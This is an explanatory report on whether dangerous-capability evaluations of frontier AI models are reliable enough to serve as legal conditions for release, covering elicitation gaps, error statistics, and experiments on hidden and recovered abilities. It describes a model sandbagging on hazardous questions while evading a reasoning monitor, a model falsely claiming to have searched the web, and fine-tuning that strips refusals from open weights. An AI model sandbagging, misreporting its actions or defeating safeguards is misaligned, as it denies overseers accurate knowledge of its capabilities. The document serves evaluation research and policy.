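# Are dangerous-capability evaluations reliable enough to serve as legal conditions for releasing AI models?

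## What capability evaluations measure and what a legal gate would ask of them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. Developers, government institutes and specialist nonprofits run these tests on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies first used the results to guide their own decisions about security and release. Some legislators and officials now want a legal gate, a rule that makes a binding consequence, such as permission to release a model, depend on a stated finding. Whether the tests are good enough for that depends on what they measure and which finding the rule requires.

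### Where the idea came from

The proposal took shape in 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that policymakers should write evaluations into the regulation of AI deployment, testing both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to do harm. They reasoned that developers don't know in advance what a general-purpose model will be able to do, so a company could unintentionally train one skilled at cyberattacks or weapons design. Their deliberately pessimistic rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed overtrust in the results among its limitations.

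Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a regulatory scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. It combined safety standards, reporting duties and enforcement, up to and including a licence to deploy a frontier model, which they compared to drug approval. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and they acknowledged that evaluation methods were immature. They hoped that future evaluations would, among other things, strongly indicate whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

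Companies acted on dangerous capabilities before governments did. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) traces the company policies to a request that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, formulated in early 2023. It asked developers to name the abilities they were not yet prepared to handle safely and to say what they would do if a model showed them. OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, that December, and by February 2025 up to 20 companies had signed commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit to write similar policies. Painter, METR's policy director, likes the format because it lets people who disagree about the pace of AI progress agree on a rule. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away should expect the rule not to apply until then, and so has little reason to object. This agreement works only if testers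 can tell when a model has the abilities the rule names.

### From a feared attack to a score

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and what currently stops them. The developer uses it to write a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a rule or company policy requires a response. Testers can rarely check the threshold directly, because that could mean having volunteers build a pathogen, so they choose proxy tasks that draw on the skills identified in the threat model. They then try to get the model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, computing time or further training, which is called elicitation. The testers score the results, usually against human experts, and somebody has to judge what the scores imply about the threshold.

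OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents each of these steps for biology. A model reaches the company's "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesises that a novice's main obstacles include laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge learned at the bench and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. The proxy tasks are therefore four sets of questions about laboratory problems. For three of them, OpenAI set the reference mark at about the 80th percentile of a group of experts. For the tacit-knowledge set, it used the experts' most common answers.

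| Question set | Questions | Expert reference mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that have both harmless and harmful uses, and a raw score can therefore understate the model's knowledge. This adjustment gives a cautious upper figure for that test. Astra beats the experts' mark on two of the four sets using raw scores, and on three using adjusted scores. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. Each method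 is defensible, and a statute that specified only "scores above expert level" would let the developer choose among them.

OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology, as a precaution. Its staff added that two of the question sets may no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and that further laboratory studies could overturn the conclusion. The reference marks are even less certain for the next threshold, "Critical", which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. For three of the four current tests, OpenAI relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and each time it said that setting the mark is difficult. Astra fell short of the mark on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology.

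The cyber assessment of the same model reached the opposite conclusion. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did, as reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

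Between those dates the evidence got much better. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted the score because Astra might have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had supplied, but recalled a different published one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the host machine, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

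### Formats

Question sets like the biology ones are the cheapest format to run. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), calls its automated assessments "broad but shallow" and uses them to decide what to investigate further. In agent tasks such as ExploitBench, the model gets tools and a computer environment and is tested on whether it reaches a goal. AISI runs multi-step simulated cyberattacks as agent tasks, and reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. Agent tasks resemble the feared act more closely than question sets do, but their targets are still simulated.

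In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model, follow up on anything worrying and form a judgment. The method is flexible but hard to standardise. Developers depend on it where automated tests are not enough. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon, and MCNAIR's outside review highlighted that this finding depended on human-intensive evaluations. Anthropic had already described the equivalent finding for Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A second panel of experts might have reached the opposite conclusion.

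Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with other available means. METR (2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either AI models or the internet alone. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of the internet group. Yet by then OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Judging by that score alone, one would have expected the AI group to do better. However, the trial's percentages amount to only four or five people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

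Such trials are also slow and expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, because a trial for every model may not be feasible. At the other extreme, a developer whose model is well behind the frontier may only compare its benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. AISI combines several formats because, in its words, "there is no one test which is the test". The most direct evidence is the least likely to be ready on the day of a release decision, which is awkward for a regulator.

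### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A test can give a false negative, clearing a model that has the dangerous capability, or a false positive, flagging a model that lacks it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and poor construct validity can cause either error. OpenAI, for example, retired a protein-binding test partly because some versions of the model had used the name of a software setting to work out how many correct answers to expect, a skill unrelated to biochemistry.

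A rule-out is a justified conclusion that a model lacks a given capability, and it needs a different kind of evidence from a positive finding. One working attack on a hardened browser shows that Astra can attack one, whereas a hundred failures would have shown only that it failed under the conditions the testers tried. Someone else might succeed by writing better prompts, attaching better tools, retraining the model, letting it run longer or pairing it with another model that is strong where it is weak. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what others could get it to do, and testers cannot observe it directly when they sign off. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. For this reason, OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound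 on capability.

A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to do badly on a set of hazardous-knowledge questions and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. Because Astra was following instructions, this is weak evidence that it would underperform unprompted, but it does mean that evaluators can't trust a low score just because such a monitor found nothing wrong.

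Painter distinguishes exploring what a model can do from setting an upper bound on its capabilities. To set an upper bound, testers give the model increasingly hard tasks until it starts to fail, then argue that the dangerous task is harder than the ones it failed. This requires tasks the model cannot do, which Painter thought were already becoming difficult to write in early 2025. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 scientists and officials helped to shape, says current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

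The asymmetry is greatest in cybersecurity, where the test can be almost the same as the harmful act. In biology, even a high score is only an indication of dangerous capability, as the novice trial suggests, so a regulator would have trouble proving that the capability is present as well as that it is absent.

### Three things a law can do with a result

A law can use evaluation results to decide which models it covers, to trigger extra duties, or to permit or refuse release.

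Evaluations can be least reliable when they are used only to help decide which models a law covers. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, since many of the duties they had in mind apply before anyone knows whether a model has them. They suggested the computing power used in training as a first criterion. An evaluation added to that criterion doesn't have to be right every time, because the developer of a harmless model flagged by mistake files some reports, and the computing criterion may still cover a dangerous model that the evaluation misses.

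When a result triggers duties, such as tighter security or closer monitoring of users, mistakes have more serious consequences, but the rule can err towards caution. OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra in August because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, well before it had a positive finding. A legislature could write the same trigger into law. Doubt would then lead to more protection, and nobody would need to prove that the capability was absent. There would also be more false positives, which would mean extra expense and inconvenience for developers and their legitimate users.

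A legal gate demands the most of evaluations when it permits a release. A regulator can refuse a licence because testers demonstrated a dangerous capability, which they are good at doing. Granting a licence because the model passed requires the tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this and proposed exempting a model from extra restrictions only if severe harm is "incredibly unlikely", even allowing for improvements that users make after release. If results were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps a year and limit who could obtain a copy. A yes-or-no gate has no such middle category, so the regulator must either count inconclusive results as passes, and give official approval to models with dangers the testers missed, or count them as failures and hold back a large share of frontier models, including harmless ones.

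Making a licence depend on evaluations also gives the developer a strong reason to pass them. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might train models on the tests, by accident or to get through an audit, and compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Some mistakes also cannot be undone, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), no regulator can recall every copy.

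Even a correct capability finding may not settle whether a model should be released. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical in cybersecurity, because it judged that its safeguards, which limit what users can get from the model, had sufficiently reduced the risk. A legal condition based on capability alone would have blocked the release. To assess risk, regulators would also have needed evidence about the safeguards, which a capability evaluation does not provide.

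## What a passed test can and cannot prove

A model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation when testers try to get it to do certain tasks and it fails. To conclude from this that the model is safe to release, a regulator has to assume a good deal about the tasks and the testers. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists those assumptions and proposes that any regulation based on evaluations should make developers defend them. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think many of the assumptions cannot yet be justified.

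### The assumptions behind a pass

Developers use evaluations both to judge a model they have already built and to decide whether it is safe to build a stronger one. For the second purpose, they look for precursor abilities, which are weaker skills they expect to see before the dangerous one. The table lists the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart identify for each purpose. They treat misuse by people separately from autonomy, meaning harm by a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes.

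| Purpose | What must be true | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an existing model | Testers have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomy |
| | A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task some other way | Perhaps for misuse; no clear way for autonomy |
| | Testers drew out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps for misuse; no clear way for autonomy |
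| Forecasting later models | Testers have considered the threats that the next models could exploit | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomy |
| | The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for an existing model |
| | Testers drew out the precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for an existing model |
| | The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor | Not at present |
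| | The gap between the two is wide enough for testers to notice | No |
| | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| | Forecasts of future ability are accurate | No track record yet |

Misuse is the easier case because testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous capabilities out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that a test could meet this standard in principle. Testers can use a version of the model that has no safety training and retrain it for the dangerous task, while the public gets only a monitored service. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, and they may not have it at all against a hostile state. With an autonomous model, testers would have to find the limit of what the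 model can do, even though it might be hiding some of its capabilities.

A regulator can check some of the assumptions behind a passed test. An auditor can establish what access, tools and time the testers had. Researchers can compare results on proxy tasks with real-world results, although that is slow. Outside experts can find gaps in a list of threats, but no one can show that the list is complete.

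The precursor assumptions are weaker. The dangerous ability might appear soon after its precursor, before the next scheduled test, or both might appear at once because the same improvement produced them. Better algorithms or tools can also close the gap between them without more computing power for training. Nobody knows how to predict the size of the gap, so a regulator can't confirm that it is wide enough. A law that controls only release depends less on the gap, because testers can examine the finished model before the public uses it. But such a law wouldn't prevent harm that a model does while the company is still training it or using it internally.

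Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justifications, and that independent experts review them. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. But they think developers have no clear way to justify several of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would halt frontier development. A regulator could keep the publication and review requirements without the automatic halt, and would at least learn what a given pass depends on.

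### How far a pass should shift the odds

A pass can be informative even when the assumptions are uncertain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(pass)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(dangerous) is the prior, the probability before the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test flags 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 70 of them and passes 30. Of the 900 harmless models, it flags 90 and passes 810. So 30 of the 840 models that pass are dangerous, or 3.6%. Of the 160 flagged models, 70 are dangerous, or about 44%.

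The answer moves a lot when the inputs do. These cases are equally hypothetical, and all keep the 10% false-alarm rate:

| Prior chance of danger | Detection rate | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 50% | 70% | 25% | 88% |

If the test actually detects only 40% of dangerous models, a pass barely lowers the original 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If instead half of all frontier models are dangerous, one in four of those that pass will be dangerous.

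The assumptions about existing models affect the result by changing the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous models the test catches. Suppose testers catch a dangerous model only if they considered the right threat, chose a valid proxy task and got the model to show the ability. If each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the test detects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of dangerous models. If each has a 75% chance, detection falls to 42%, so a developer could be fairly confident of every assumption and still have a test that misses more than half of dangerous models.

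Reducing false alarms makes a fail much stronger evidence of danger but hardly changes what a pass means. A test that requires a working cyberattack might raise false alarms on only 1% of harmless models. In the original example, a model that failed would then have an 89% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed would still have a 3.3% chance. With false alarms back at 10%, the test would have to detect about 99.2% of dangerous models to reduce the chance of danger after a pass to 0.1%.

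A regulator would struggle to estimate the values in the formula. Researchers can measure a detection rate only on models they already know have the capability. The prior is a judgment, and well-informed people disagree about it. It should also rise as models improve, so a pass on an unchanged test is less reassuring with each new generation.

### What a run of failures establishes

Suppose a model attempts a task 300 times, independently, and never succeeds. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 300 straight failures would be (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. For n attempts without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers use the same rule to show that a side effect seen in none of 300 patients might still affect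 one in 100 (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*).

Someone with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99^100). How much this matters depends on the harm. A hacker may be able to run an attack hundreds of times and see immediately whether it worked, whereas somebody following faulty laboratory instructions could lose weeks and never learn what went wrong. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success, which is hardly feasible if each attempt takes an AI agent several hours.

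The error bars that developers usually calculate can hide even this much uncertainty. For a score s on N questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N). This is zero when the model gets every question wrong, which wrongly implies certainty that it lacks the ability. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, both put the upper limit on its success rate at about 16%.

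These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Testers learn less from 300 questions drawn from ten laboratory scenarios than from 300 unrelated questions, because a model that misunderstands a scenario will probably get most of the questions about it wrong.

Many evaluators don't report error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that most question-and-answer tests lacked them and explained how to calculate them. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating them, reported that the literature still largely treats scores as exact. It also reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. A law that cleared any model scoring below an older one already judged safe would therefore have to specify how far below, because a small gap could be due to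 chance.

### Errors that more trials don't reduce

All of this concerns sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of trials and shrinks as testers run more. Systematic error comes from a fault that affects every trial, such as weak prompts or missing tools, and more trials do not reduce it. For example, a model might succeed once in 1,000 attempts with the testers' prompts but once in five with an attacker's. Another 10,000 attempts with the testers' prompts would give a more precise estimate of the first rate but would not reveal the second. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which better tools raised one model's success rate at exploiting a type of software flaw from 5% to 71%.

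GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on OpenAI's 60 tacit-knowledge questions, but both sampling error and the way refusals are counted could make that score misleading. If the questions are independent, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 74%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why Astra scored below the experts' 80%. Counting refusals as correct raised the score to 90%, a change larger than the width of the interval. More questions would have narrowed the interval but would not have settled how to count refusals.

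Drug researchers face the same problem. When a study reports no side effects, Loke and colleagues ask how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. Studies that use checklists or active monitoring find substantially more side effects than studies that wait for patients to report them.

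Researchers are also developing ways to estimate behaviour too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Most of this work measures how often a model misbehaves or answers a request it should refuse, so it bears more directly on safeguards than on capability, but the statistical difficulty is the same. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

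Brute force on that scale is expensive, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such results from much smaller tests. They measured each query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but an attacker who adapts to the model has strong reason to send different ones.

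OpenAI researchers have since checked similar forecasts against real use (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They had a new model write the next reply in conversations from users of an earlier model, then compared the rate of each type of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

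The same study shows how much a statistical guarantee can depend on the people reading the results. From about 700,000 replies sampled after release, Williams and colleagues calculated that they would probably notice any new type of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This limit is more cautious than the rule of three alone, which would give one seven times lower, because they required ten sightings of each new type and allowed for up to ten types. But the calculation still assumes that their audit never overlooks a type that appears ten times. Even a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

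*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer queries because it splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce a runaway one, then the probability of a runaway answer is 0.1%. The researchers applied the method to 12 models, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. Their estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts used, and they warn against reading the figures as rates in actual use. A regulator who wrote a maximum failure rate into law would also have to specify the prompts.

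### The case for an imperfect test

A test can be worth running even if it cannot prove that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that developers should run evaluations even when they cannot justify the assumptions, as long as nobody presents the results as proof of safety. In the illustration with 1,000 models, the test misses three dangerous models in ten, but releasing only the models that pass would still put 30 dangerous models into use instead of the 100 that would be in use if everything were released. It would also hold back 90 harmless models.

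The comparison holds only if everyone stays as careful as before. Suppose that safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm from any dangerous model, and that developers would otherwise apply them to all 1,000 models. If a pass lets developers drop the safeguards, and they do, the 30 dangerous models that pass will do three times as much harm as all 100 would have done with safeguards, so the test will have made things worse. Regulators can avoid this by treating a pass as one reason for confidence and still requiring other protections.

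Imperfect tests can also give warning of a trend. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model that places every danger on a single scale, where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. If a threshold lies at T and an AI system has reached level y, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from T to y. This chance is zero at the moment of crossing and grows as the system moves further past the threshold. With a constant sensitivity of 0.7 per unit, for example, the tests would have about a 50% chance of detecting the crossing when the system is one unit past the threshold and a 75% chance at two units. The warning therefore comes after the threshold has been crossed, and the delay grows if developers improve their models faster than evaluators improve the tests.

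A legislature can allow for the delay by setting the threshold below the level it fears. Barnett and Thiergart also recommend conservative red lines, though their reason is that a model may be able to do much more in the real world than it did in testing. They would have a developer halt when its model crosses a red line, until the developer can make a stronger argument for safety. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also holds back more of the harmless ones, so where to set it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

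## Experiments on how much capability testing misses

Researchers can measure parts of the elicitation gap in experiments, although testers cannot see it when they sign off on a model. In some experiments, researchers put more effort into testing the same model and compare the scores. In others, they build a model with a deliberately hidden ability and check whether testers can recover it.

By 2023, researchers had evidence that a finished model could do more than its first scores suggested. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some changes made after training improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power, at less than 1% of the cost. Newer experiments show that the gap varies widely with the kind of task and what testers add to the model.

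### Larger computing budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens an AI agent can use on a task and record a failure if it reaches the cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised their caps on private sets of cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, so a test with the lower cap would have recorded failures on those tasks. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI cautioned that it had run too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

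A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the gap as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Part of the explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the minimum an agent uses grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A low cap therefore rules out long tasks, however capable the model is. In AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. Cyber thresholds are mostly about long, multi-step attacks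 of this kind.

The gap is much smaller in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger budgets than usual on five public tests, with ten attempts at each task. The models could submit several answers per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was right. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct.

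| Test | Subject | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
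| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The two software tests show small gains partly because testers already use large budgets for them. On HealthBench, by contrast, multiplying a small budget by more than 600 made almost no difference, so a regulator can't assume that every low score would rise with a larger budget.

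For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's results for ten models on 71 tasks, with five attempts at each. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The researchers counted a gain of as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in the budget as improvement, so some of the models may have been close to their limits, but the study did not find those limits. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets, so a cap high enough for one generation may be too low for the next.

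Feedback also affected scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they did not. AISI's cyber tests also gave this kind of feedback, which is fairly realistic for hacking because a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked. Someone growing a pathogen would get slower and less reliable feedback.

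### Better tools and prompts

A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and take one action after another. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, better tools raised a success rate from 5% to 71%, but METR (2026) found that a good scaffold does not always make a large difference. METR compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on its software tasks and estimated the time horizon of each combination of model and scaffold.

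Neither product did significantly better than METR's scaffold. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often the ranking would change. Claude Code beat the scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if the two were equally good, and Codex beat it in only 14.5%. METR then worried that it had given Claude Code too few tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimate barely changed.

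This is good evidence against the idea that a much better scaffold can always be found. However, it covers two models and one kind of work, and companies design these products for users who check in on the agent, but METR's tests ran unsupervised. METR had also developed its own scaffolds beforehand, so an evaluator with a crude scaffold could still miss a lot. Results on software tasks are also weak evidence of how much an attacker would gain from specialist hacking tools.

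### Removing refusals and training further

Someone who has a model's weights can go beyond prompting and train the model to stop refusing, then train it for a harmful task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did both to the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models before the company published the weights. They simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

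The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it worse at general tasks. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the overall improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from training with the browser. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on that task.

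Training hardly helped in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance, and no version completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise scores by removing refusals, and the browser was seldom useful. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but no extra method added more than four points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

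On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained models generally scored below o3, which the company had placed under its High threshold, except for a single point on a set of tacit-knowledge questions. On four outside tests by SecureBio, the biology version performed about as well as o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even a retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the original model.

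Few published studies try as hard as this one to find out what an attacker could do with a model, but Wallace and colleagues listed several ways they might have fallen short. Their training dataset was small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, although other researchers had improved results by having models delegate work to one another. They also did not put back the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

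### Testing before and after safeguards

The public model's score of zero on the long-form biology questions accurately measured its behaviour but greatly understated its underlying capability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should therefore test each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The first test estimates what an attacker could get by stealing the weights or defeating the safeguards. The second shows how well the safeguards work.

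They illustrated the difference with four models. To estimate knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. They then turned some of these into 39 openly dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
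| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

OpenAI's two models had about the same underlying ability, but GPT-4o complied with far more requests. The compliance rates alone would put o1 in the same group as Claude and Gemini. That grouping might be good enough for a service where the company controls access, but it would be a serious mistake if the company planned to publish the weights. The compliance rates are rough because they are based on 39 requests, and Bowen and colleagues had to estimate underlying ability indirectly because they had no versions of the models without safeguards.

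They had the same problem as most outside evaluators. They reviewed company reports and independent assessments and found that companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards, and that independent testers mostly worked with the safeguarded version. Terms such as "low-refusal" also had no fixed meaning, so two companies could both claim to have tested without safeguards even if they had done quite different things.

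### Models with a known hidden ability

In all these experiments, nobody knows the model's true ability. If a method doesn't improve performance, it may have failed, or there may have been no hidden ability to find. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

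Further training usually recovered hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good examples but could still recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability.

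Training recovered only part of the hidden ability when the examples were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well, and adding more examples didn't help. For instance, models trained on reference explanations of mistakes in code performed much worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

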